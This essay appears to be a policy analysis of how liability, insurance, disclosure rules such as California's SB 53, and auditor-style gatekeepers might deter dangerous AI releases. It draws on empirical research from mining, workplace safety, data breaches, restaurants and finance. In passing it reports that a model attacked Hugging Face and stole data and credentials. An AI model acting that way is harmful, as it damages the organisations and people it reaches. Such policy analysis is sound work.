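A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it little reason to worry about losses beyond that point. What a developer expects to pay under strict liability is roughly

t × P × min(L, A)

where P is the probability of the disaster, L the damage, A the company's assets, and t the chance that victims can trace the harm to the company and prove it. Take a 0.1% chance of $100 billion in damage, and a developer worth $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million even if victims are certain to win. If they have a 50% chance, it expects to pay $5 million, a twentieth of the harm.

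Weil would require developers to carry insurance from the time they begin using a model internally, or even earlier. This could bring back a check before release. If a developer could not legally operate without cover, an insurer that refused it would be a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, with its own money at stake. But insurers, like regulators, need to estimate risk, and Weil accepts that some AI risks are too large, or too likely to affect many policyholders at once, for anyone to insure.

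For those, he proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter. Courts would impose them after smaller accidents and scale them to the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct might have caused. In the example above, the company could not pay $90 billion of the possible damage, so it can ignore $90 million of expected harm. If the same conduct has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that victims can prove, a court would have to add $900 million in each such case to make up the difference.

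A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, the same problem regulators face. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Hugging Face lost some internal data and credentials and had to clean up, so even full compensation might support punitive damages of only a small fraction of $900 million. A legislature would probably have to write a new remedy.

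The harm was hard to trace even in this case. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not identify the model that had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. In July Hugging Face did not seem inclined to sue, though California has since brought a case. A developer facing strict liability for billions of dollars would have more reason to stay silent, so liability needs a reporting duty like the one in SB 53. Under SB 53, however, incident reports go to the state, and no one is required to tell the victim.

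The hypothetical company is a harder case for liability because the user who makes a weapon with its model's help intends the deaths. Under the principle in the Rhode Island and New York bills, the developer pays automatically only if no user intended or negligently caused what the system did. The victims' families would therefore have to prove negligence, and their best evidence would be the company's own transparency report. The company would argue that the murderer, not the model, caused the deaths.

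## Whether publishing information changes what companies do

A disclosure rule can prevent a harmful release only if companies act differently when outsiders will read about what they did. Supporters think companies often will, while critics who want a power to block releases think publicity changes little. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so most of the evidence comes from other industries, where economists have measured how injuries, identity theft and food poisoning changed after disclosure rules took effect.

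A company that has to publish its safety record might have become safer anyway. Researchers therefore look for similar companies that did not have to publish, and usually estimate the effect as

(change under the rule) − (change without the rule)

If injuries fell by 20% at mines that published their records and by 7% at mines that did not, the estimated effect of publishing would be 13 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if injuries would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the rule, and many disputes in this research are about whether they would have.

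### Mines and workplaces

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must now list their safety violations in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also tell investors within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger. The mine safety regulator already posted all of this information online, typically within a day of an inspection.

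*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines covered by the rule with about 23,500 whose owners were not registered. Safety citations in the covered mines fell by 11% relative to the others, or from roughly 80 to 71 per 1,000 inspection hours, and injuries fell by 13%. The covered mines also produced less per hour of work, which cost their owners about 0.9% of revenue.

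Investor reactions seem to explain part of the effect. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after companies announced an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that fund ownership fell more than twice as much when a danger appeared in a company's filing as when it appeared only on the regulator's website. Senior managers also had to sign the reports, which made it harder for them to say they did not know about a subsidiary's violations.

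The main weakness of this evidence is that the rule followed a disaster, and public anger might have put more pressure on large listed companies than on small private ones even without the new filings. Christensen and colleagues tested this using a 2006 mine safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded to that law in the same way, which makes public anger a less likely explanation. Inspectors may also have hesitated to write citations that would hurt a company's share price. But they did not start writing more of the minor citations that owners could leave out of their reports, and leniency would not explain the fall in injuries.

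*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found a much larger effect from press releases. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so the cutoff comes close to a random experiment. Johnson used it to measure the effect on nearby workplaces. After a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at others in the same sector within five kilometres, and there were also fewer serious accidents.

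Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Johnson's 2017 draft conservatively estimated 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the method. In both versions, workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Workers there could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and employers apparently made improvements before workers demanded them. The effect was also larger where local newspapers were healthy. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that press releases may therefore have less effect as unions and local papers decline.

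Johnson's estimate applies only to fines near the cutoff. Part of the effect may also have come from fear of inspectors, since nearby managers also learned from the press releases that OSHA was active in their area. OSHA issued a press release only after its inspectors had entered the workplace, compared it with written standards and imposed a fine. Under SB 53, the developer describes its own model and no official has to examine it. Johnson's result is therefore better evidence for publishing what inspectors find than for having companies describe themselves.

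### Data breaches

Software companies have been subject to one kind of disclosure rule for more than 20 years. In 2003 California began requiring organizations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and by 2018 every other state had a similar law. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare states that already had a law with states that did not.

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate the laws' effect. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. The complaints came from victims, and many victims never report the crime or learn how the thief got their data.

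The effect of breach notification laws on identity theft may not have lasted. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found less identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over the full 2005 to 2019 period. They did not find fewer or smaller breaches. Other researchers, who tracked individual firms instead of state totals, did find fewer breaches after the laws took effect.

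Two features of breach disclosure laws make their effects hard to measure. A company has to follow the law of the state where its customer lives, so an Oregon shop with Californian customers was subject to California's law before Oregon had one. If the shop improved security for all its customers, Oregonians would benefit too, and comparing the two states would understate the law's effect. The laws also reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet, so the number of known breaches can rise while security improves. Partly for this reason, Romanosky and colleagues measured identity theft instead.

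Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of the laws' provisions separately. The basic duty to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by only about 3% to 5%, and a duty to notify state regulators by about 10%. Where companies had to send notices even about breaches they considered low-risk, reports rose by about 5%. This may be because people who receive many needless warnings stop paying attention to them, or because the warnings prompt more victims to file reports.

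There is little sign that customers punished Home Depot, an American hardware chain, for a data breach, though lawmakers had expected them to punish careless companies. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that hackers had stolen card numbers from the chain's tills. The company estimated that they took 56 million. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared sales at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with sales at 114 stores that had no Lowe's that close. Angry customers could easily switch if there was a Lowe's nearby, so sales should have fallen further at those Home Depot stores. The researchers found no such difference over the next ten weeks or so.

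However, the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a relative fall of about 16% in sales, though probably not one of more than about 5% in customer visits. The data also cover only one bank's debit card payments. Even so, Home Depot's customers had more reason to leave than most customers of an AI company would, because the thieves had taken their own card numbers. If most customers stay, investors, courts or regulators have to deter a company from a dangerous release.

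### Restaurants, surgeons and factories

Supporters of disclosure often cite Los Angeles County, which has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C since 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, compared with the rest of California.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the result and concluded that it did not hold up. Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the years before grading began. As the outbreak faded, hospital admissions also fell sharply in neighbouring counties, none of which had changed its grading. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties and found the same apparent effect. They also found that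 a handful of outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so a few years of data cannot reliably reveal even a large benefit.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, but Jin and Leslie conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. The restaurant hygiene grades could also have influenced restaurants across the county line, which would hide their effect in that comparison. The evidence is now consistent with either a real benefit or no benefit.

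The evidence that diners react is better. *Digitizing Disclosure*, an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores online reduced purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants compared with the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to earn a second. However, the Transparency Policy Project notes that inspectors in some places have become more lenient over time, and in San Diego this led to grade inflation, which makes grades less useful to diners.

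Disclosure seems to have done harm in heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' death rates for heart bypass operations. A surgeon can improve this rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. It included everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so surgeons' choice of patients could not skew the comparison. Surgeons shifted their operations towards healthier people, costs rose, and the sickest patients did worse. The published rates were meant to account for how ill each patient was, but surgeons could see risks that were not in the data. The study covers only the first few years, and the benefits may have taken longer to appear.

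The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, makes American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release into the environment. Romanosky and colleagues summarize two early studies of it. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies lost an average of 0.3% of their share value, or $4.1 million, on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions the most.

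But factories estimate their own releases, so a company can reduce its figure by changing the calculation. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show reductions as large as the companies had reported. The inventory's effect is also hard to measure because other pollution laws were getting stricter and all the large polluters had to start reporting at the same time, which left no good comparison group.

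### Why many disclosure rules fail

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure rules usually disappoint because they require too much of too many people. Lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to present it honestly and clearly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it well. If there were five such steps and each independently succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

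Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure fails mainly because of its readers. Most people do not want to study a complicated subject before every decision, and each new form competes for attention with all the others. An American home loan, for example, can involve 50 different disclosure forms. They also think legislators keep adding disclosure rules, whether or not the rules work, because they cost the state little and offend few people.

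Their argument is mainly about ordinary people who face unfamiliar choices, so it applies less to a developer's transparency report, whose likely readers include researchers, journalists and large business customers. Mine safety filings, which also had expert readers, had an effect.

Graham is more hopeful. *Full Disclosure* (2007), which she wrote with Archon Fung and David Weil, examines 18 disclosure policies and describes success as a cycle. People receive the information when they are making a decision, it changes what they choose, and the company notices and finds it worthwhile to improve. For example, a diner sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window and goes elsewhere, and the owner notices the lost business and cleans the kitchen. The cycle breaks if the diner has nowhere else to eat, or if the owner does not know why business is down.

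Fung, Graham and Weil also expect a good disclosure rule to improve with use, as its readers demand wider and more accurate information. Financial reporting improved this way, with help from the accountants and auditors who came to depend on it. In her later essay on AI, Graham warns that this process can take years or decades. Such slow improvement would do little to prevent the release of a dangerous model that is ready now.

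Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, apply this research to rules on training data, such as California's AB 2013. They identify three mistaken assumptions lawmakers make: that the information they require will serve their purpose, that companies will report it accurately, and that accurate reports will change how companies behave.

The first assumption fails when an author wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. She would need to search the training data, but AB 2013 gives her only a general description of it. On the second assumption, Shen and colleagues point to the nutrition label, which many people want to copy for AI. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels from 1998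 to 2008. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and the consumer law that probably applies caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

Even an accurate report may achieve nothing if every developer trains on much the same material from the internet, because customers who object will find no better supplier. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After a law required American food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies risked less by declaring it unnecessarily than by failing to declare it. An AI developer could similarly meet its duty to disclose by attaching the same serious warning to every model, which customers would learn to ignore.

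Shen and colleagues analyse rules about training data rather than catastrophic risk, and they did not measure the rules' effects. SB 53 has stronger enforcement because it makes the Attorney General responsible for it and sets a larger penalty. But it lets developers choose their own tests, so a transparency report may still lack the information a reader needs.

### One release of one model

In the cases where disclosure worked best, companies could keep improving the conduct they had to report, readers could easily understand the measure, and someone had a reason and the means to react. These conditions are mostly absent when a company releases a single new AI model.

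| Case | Is the conduct repeated? | What readers see | Who can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety filings | Yes, with inspections at least two to four times a year | Violations and penalties | Investors and senior managers |
| Workplace press releases | Yes, every working day | Violations and a fine, found by inspectors | Workers, where unions are strong |
| Data breach notices | Yes, security is continuous | News that a breach has happened | Customers who can protect their accounts; regulators |
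| Hygiene grades | Yes, every meal | One letter | Diners choosing where to eat |
| Release of one AI model | No, for that model | A developer's summary of its own assessment | Business customers and investors, usually after release |

A mine owner with a bad record can improve it within a few months, but a developer that publishes its report on the day of release has already made its decision, so readers can influence only what it does next. That influence may be considerable, because large developers release many models and do not want a reputation for recklessness. A scandal at one developer might also make its competitors more careful, just as workplaces in Johnson's study improved after news about a neighbour. But neither effect would prevent the first dangerous release, which could itself cause a catastrophe.

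AI also has no equivalent of the hygiene grade. A developer could publish the share of attacks that got past its model's safeguards, but that figure depends on how hard the attackers tried. A developer that reports 5% may have a safer model than one that reports 2%, if its testers were better. If customers choose by the published number, each developer has a reason to test less thoroughly, much as surgeons had a reason to avoid the sickest patients. Having the same outside testers examine every model would make the figures comparable, but developers might then prepare their models for those tests and neglect other dangers.

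The greatest difference is in what people can gain by reacting to a disclosure. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects her own health, and someone who hears about a data breach can freeze her credit. But a business that stops using a model because the model could help someone build a biological weapon loses a useful tool and is no safer from that weapon. Most of the people at risk are not customers. Similarly, Jin and Leslie noted in the magazine Choices that restaurant hygiene tends to be worse in tourist areas, where customers seldom come back and a bad reputation does the owner less harm.

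Investors may be a better audience. If a developer worth $10 billion lost 0.41% of its value, as the mining companies did on average, it would lose $41 million. That is less than the $60 million the hypothetical company expected to gain from releasing its model early, so it would still release early even if it were certain of the loss. A report about biological weapons might frighten investors much more than a mine inspection does, particularly if they expected lawsuits. But they would have to believe the danger could cost the company money, and a carefully worded summary may not convince them.

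A 13% fall in injuries is a good result for a mine safety rule because mines injure many people every year. If disclosure prevented the same share of catastrophic AI releases, 87 out of 100 would still happen. The evidence therefore gives more reason to expect disclosure to improve a developer's routine work, such as its security and incident handling, than to expect it to stop one particular release.

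### How an experiment could test this for AI

The state AI laws will be hard to study with the usual methods. Developers release the same models across the country, and anyone in Texas can read a report written for California, so there are no unaffected states to use as a comparison. The $500 million revenue threshold resembles OSHA's cutoff, but very few frontier developers are close enough to it to compare those just above with those just below.

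In a 2022 presentation, Johnson described the ideal experiment for workplaces, in which OSHA would choose at random which violators to publicize. A regulator could do something similar with AI releases. Each developer would give an independent evaluator its finished risk assessment, planned release date and a description of its safeguards. A lottery would then decide whether the public summary came out 30 days before the release or on the same day. The evaluator would run the same tests on the model before the lottery and at release, and would record whether the developer delayed the release, cancelled it or strengthened the safeguards.

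If developers made more changes when the summary came out early, early publication would be the cause. Developers might also take more care with every model because they could not predict the lottery's outcome. Measuring that effect would require a third group of releases with no public summary, but SB 53 does not allow large developers to release models without one.

The experiment would take years. Suppose developers make an important safety change in 20% of releases with same-day publication and in 40% with early publication. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 79 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 covered releases a year, this would take a little over three years. If early publication raised the share by 13%, from 20% to 22.6%, the researcher would need about 7,800 releases in total, which would take more than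 150 years.

No study of this kind could count the catastrophes that disclosure prevented. Food poisoning outbreaks were too rare to settle the argument over restaurant grades, and AI catastrophes should be much rarer. If 5% of releases were dangerous, a sample of 158 would include only about eight. Researchers would learn more about those eight from the companies' internal records of what managers knew, what they expected the public to do, and why they went ahead or stopped.

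## The record of financial gatekeepers and how far it applies to AI

A developer's transparency report covers only what the developer chose to test and report. An outside gatekeeper might cover what the developer leaves out, and finance has relied on gatekeepers for most of a century. Auditors approve companies' accounts, rating agencies grade their debts, investment banks sell their shares and ordinary banks move their money. Any of them can turn a client away, but many have gone ahead when they should have refused.

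| Gatekeeper | What it saw | What it could refuse | What it stood to lose by agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor | The company's books and its managers' explanations | Approval of the annual accounts | Other clients' trust, lawsuits, its right to audit |
| Credit rating agencies before 2008 | The issuer's data on the debts behind a security | A high rating | Investors' trust, with little regulation |
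| Underwriters under Section 11 of the Securities Act | The company's business, records and draft prospectus | To sell the shares | Damages up to the price of the shares it sold |
| Banks that report suspicious transactions | Customers' identities and payments | A payment or an account | Fines for failing to report |

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, even though it had a power over Enron that outside assessors of AI models lack over their clients. Listed American companies must publish audited accounts, so refusing to approve Enron's would have alarmed investors and regulators at once.

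On Kraakman's theory, a firm with thousands of clients should not have risked its reputation for one of them. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, replies that a reputation is an asset like any other, and a firm may rationally use it up if the profit is high enough. Audit firms also had consulting fees to protect. Partnoy cites a study of 1,240 American companies in which the average consulting fee was $3.2 million a year, compared with $1.3 million for the average audit fee.

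In the earlier calculation, an auditor whose clients all paid equal fees needed at least 22 clients before refusing to sign became more profitable than signing. If one client bought both an audit and consulting at these average prices while the others bought only audits, the auditor would need 71. A firm of Andersen's size had far more than that. But in practice the decision may belong to a partner whose income and career depend on a single large client. That partner has no other clients to lose, so signing is always the better choice on fees alone.

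Langenbucher's paper *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) adds that reputation keeps gatekeepers honest only if outsiders can tell when one has failed. Reputation also loses value in a boom, when investors pay less attention to who signed the accounts.

Even an auditor who wants to refuse to approve a company's accounts may lack the evidence to do so. Ernst & Young received warnings about an accounting scheme at HealthSouth, a hospital company, nearly a year before the fraud came to light, but the firm's partners could not confirm them. The public tends to expect auditors to find every serious error, but auditors lack the investigative powers of the police, and accounting rules leave many judgments to managers.

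Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved control over the auditor from a company's managers to an audit committee of independent directors, so that auditors could report doubts to someone other than the managers.

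The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not require this. The Act also left auditors' liability largely as it was. Germany made similar choices after the accounting fraud at Wirecard, a payments company. It raised the limits on what a careless auditor can owe a client and removed them for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue auditors.

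It is hard to know how much fraud these reforms prevented. Sarbanes-Oxley covered nearly all listed companies at about the same time, so there was no good comparison group, and Andersen's collapse in 2002 had already frightened the surviving firms. If inspectors now find fewer bad audits, auditors may have improved or inspectors may have become more lenient. A fall in known frauds could likewise mean that companies hide them better.

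The government has also taken more control over stockbrokers and exchanges, which once largely regulated themselves. Frazier says William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted the government to keep its power ready but in reserve. By 1975 Congress had given the SEC wider power to review and change the private bodies' rules because self-regulation had left gaps. Frazier expects the government to take more control over a private AI regulator too.

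### Rating agencies before and after 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their highest ratings to many securities backed by American home loans, then downgraded them when the loans failed. The bank that issued a security paid for its rating and could go to another agency if it expected a better rating there.

A rating agency could not forbid a sale, but several laws relied on ratings, for instance to decide which debts a regulated investor could hold, so a low rating could put off many buyers. Partnoy has called this a "regulatory licence". An agency could sell access to those buyers even if its ratings were unreliable, so its income depended less on its reputation.

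Two studies from 2011 suggest that the agencies' incentives, and not only their ignorance, distorted the ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes both. In one, Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debts divided into slices of different risk. The staff who monitored existing ratings judged the risks more accurately than the more commercial team that issued them, so the agency already had better estimates than the ones it sold. The gap between the two teams' estimates predicted later downgrades.

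Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for their work upfront, so that less of their income would depend on the final rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC more power to supervise them, tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and made them publish statistics on how their ratings had performed. It also removed some references to ratings from federal rules, which reduced the value of the regulatory licence. The European Union requires agencies to register and disclose their methods, and in some cases requires issuers to change agencies.

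After these reforms, issuers still hire and pay the rating agencies, a few agencies still dominate the market, and the international rules on bank capital still use some of their ratings. Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to bring fraud claims against the agencies, but Langenbucher notes that this had limited effect in practice.

### Underwriters and suspicious payments

An underwriter is an investment bank that sells a company's new shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought the shares can sue the underwriter if the registration statement was false or left out something important. To avoid liability, the underwriter must prove that it investigated the company reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the document said. The buyers do not have to prove that it was careless. Langenbucher describes this as "near-strict" liability.

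The rule gives a bank good reason to question managers before the sale, when it can still refuse to go ahead. But a bank can also protect itself by collecting evidence that it investigated carefully, whether or not it found anything. Gatekeepers may therefore work harder to escape liability than to prevent the wrong, which *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists among the known weaknesses of such rules.

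An offering also involves lawyers and accountants, and each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010) finds gaps in American securities law that arise when several firms divide the work, and suggests reforms to make the firms cooperate. OpenAI has divided its outside assessments among four organizations, so all four could miss a danger that none of them was assigned to check.

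A more basic limit of Section 11 is that it makes underwriters liable only for false descriptions. Under the same rule for AI, a gatekeeper could approve the hypothetical company's truthful report on its dangerous model without risking liability.

Banks that report suspicious transactions have to judge their customers' conduct. An American bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime must report it to the Treasury's financial crimes unit and may not tell the customer. The report does not by itself stop the payment, though the bank may refuse it or close the account. The bank sees who paid whom and how much, but rarely the crime behind the payment.

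A bank that can be fined for failing to file a report, but not for filing a needless one, will file too many. Suppose a report costs $100 to prepare and the fine for missing one is $500,000. A bank that cares only about money will then file whenever it sees more than a 0.02% chance of being fined if it doesn't. With these figures, it would report many innocent customers, and investigators would have to sort the useful reports from the rest.

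The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how well the system works. Better measures would be how many reports lead to an investigation and how much criminal money the authorities seize because of the reports, although neither counts the criminals who avoid banks for fear of being reported.

Anthropic's draft bill would put AI evaluators in a similar position by requiring them to report imminent risks. Defining those risks narrowly would limit needless reports but also let evaluators keep quiet about dangers just outside the definition.

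### How much a gatekeeper should pay

Lawyers disagree about whether auditors should be liable for investors' losses from a client's fraud only if they were negligent, or even if they were careful, which is called strict liability. Under strict liability, courts do not have to decide what a careful audit would have involved, a question that is expensive to litigate. Critics say auditors cannot always tell honest clients from dishonest ones, so they would have to charge both for the risk. If two of an auditor's 100 clients were frauds that would each cost it $50 million, it would have to add $1 million to every client's bill. Some honest companies might then stay off the stock market.

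The best-known exchange on this is between Partnoy and John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia. Langenbucher counts Coffee among the scholars who prefer negligence, but also mentions his modified version of strict liability. According to Partnoy, Coffee would keep a fault-based rule only for lawyers, and both men think auditors should be strictly liable up to a limit, though they disagree about the limit.

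Coffee would cap what the auditor pays at a multiple of its highest recent annual income from the client, for example ten times. Partnoy would make the auditor pay a percentage of whatever the company has to pay investors. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), he proposed that auditors and other gatekeepers agree this percentage with the client, subject to a legal minimum, and publish it. They would lose the defence of having investigated carefully.

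If an auditor earns $4.5 million a year from a client (the sum of the two average fees above), Coffee's cap would be $45 million, and Partnoy's share might be 5%.

| Company pays investors | Auditor's bill under Coffee's cap | Auditor's bill at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Up to $20 million | $1 million |
| $2 billion | $45 million | $100 million |

Partnoy objects to the cap mainly because he thinks it would make auditors too careful about small frauds and not careful enough about large ones. Coffee worries that a percentage could bankrupt an audit firm. In one of his examples, a company loses $50 billion in market value, 10% of which would be $5 billion. Partnoy answers that companies pay investors only a fraction of such losses, and that the average settlement of an American securities class action in 2002 was $24.3 million.

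Coffee also fears that managers planning risky accounting will look for an auditor with a low percentage. This is Partnoy's main reason for wanting a legal minimum percentage. He hopes that investors will notice the published figure, since it is a single measure of how far the auditor is willing to vouch for the accounts.

Neither American nor German law has made auditors strictly liable to investors. The evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes mostly from elsewhere.

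### A randomized trial with polluting factories

Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of this kind with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute a lot have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends the results to the factory and the regulator.

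The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees, could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and both sides said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Measuring the pollution properly would usually have cost more than factories paid, so some auditors probably did not measure it.

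The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old rules. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
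- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' earned more than those whose readings were not.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also checked factories under the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

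Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, and the share of readings misreported this way fell to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the whole legal limit of 30. Water pollution fell most, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

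The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It hardly changed because the reductions in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the resulting actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a factory's electricity or water. When they found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the actions were this severe.

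Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits. They tested the parts of the reform as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher readings when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not assign it at random. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people who checked them.

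The trial is the best support for the Californian proposal to have officials assign AI auditors, as long as officials also adopt the rest of the package. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe or skip the work if nobody repeated the tests. Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator could shut a factory down, but an unfavourable audit report in Illinois will not stop a release.

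### Why Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI auditors

Langenbucher doubts that strict liability would work for the people who now check AI systems. Financial auditors and their clients know what terms such as "materiality" and "going concern" mean, but researchers and lawyers still disagree about what makes an AI system "fair" or "explainable". The laws are also new and vague, so an AI auditor often has to predict what a court or standards body will later require. Under strict liability, the auditor would have to pay when it guessed wrong.

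AI auditors also tend to see less than the public thinks. A company may engage an auditor only to test a hiring tool for bias, but customers may take the certificate as approval of the whole product. An auditor with such limited access cannot prevent every failure without great expense. Langenbucher warns that it could face lawsuits it had no reasonable way to defend, and that it would protect itself by checking too broadly instead of taking the right amount of care.

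Reputation is also a weaker safeguard in AI auditing than in financial auditing. Large accounting firms have reputations to protect, but they may also sell consulting to the companies whose AI they check. A new auditing start-up has no reputation to lose and may profit by attracting its first clients with lenient audits.

The argument about vague standards does not clearly favour negligence over strict liability. Partnoy supports strict liability partly because courts find it expensive to decide how careful a gatekeeper should have been, and this would be even harder to decide with AI. Many of Langenbucher's examples concern hiring and lending, where people may dispute whether any harm occurred. But if someone uses a model to kill 50 people, the harm is obvious even when nobody can agree on how the model should have been tested.

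The amount of money involved is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an auditor will lose a developer's yearly fee of $5 million if it refuses to approve a model, and the model could cause $10 billion in damage. An auditor that cares only about money will refuse if

r × M > $5 million

Here r is the chance of the disaster and M is the most the auditor would have to pay. With Coffee's cap of ten times the fee, M is $50 million and the auditor refuses to sign only if r is above 10%. If it has to pay 5% of the damage, M is $500 million and it refuses if r is above 1%. In the earlier example, which assumed the same damage, an authority weighing the public's losses would block a model at about 2%. Under Coffee's cap, the auditor would therefore approve some models that the authority would block, while under Partnoy's 5% share it would refuse some that the authority would allow. But a start-up auditor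 with $20 million in assets cannot pay more than that under any rule, so it would refuse only if r were above 25%.

Langenbucher proposes making auditors more open and supervising them better. They would publish their testing methods and standards, and give each client a short certificate or score that outsiders could read without learning the client's secrets. Other auditors could then improve on the methods, and bad auditors would be easier to spot. She accepts that this would reveal some of the auditors' own commercial secrets and might lock in standards too early. If auditors published tests for weapons knowledge, developers could also train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn where to look.

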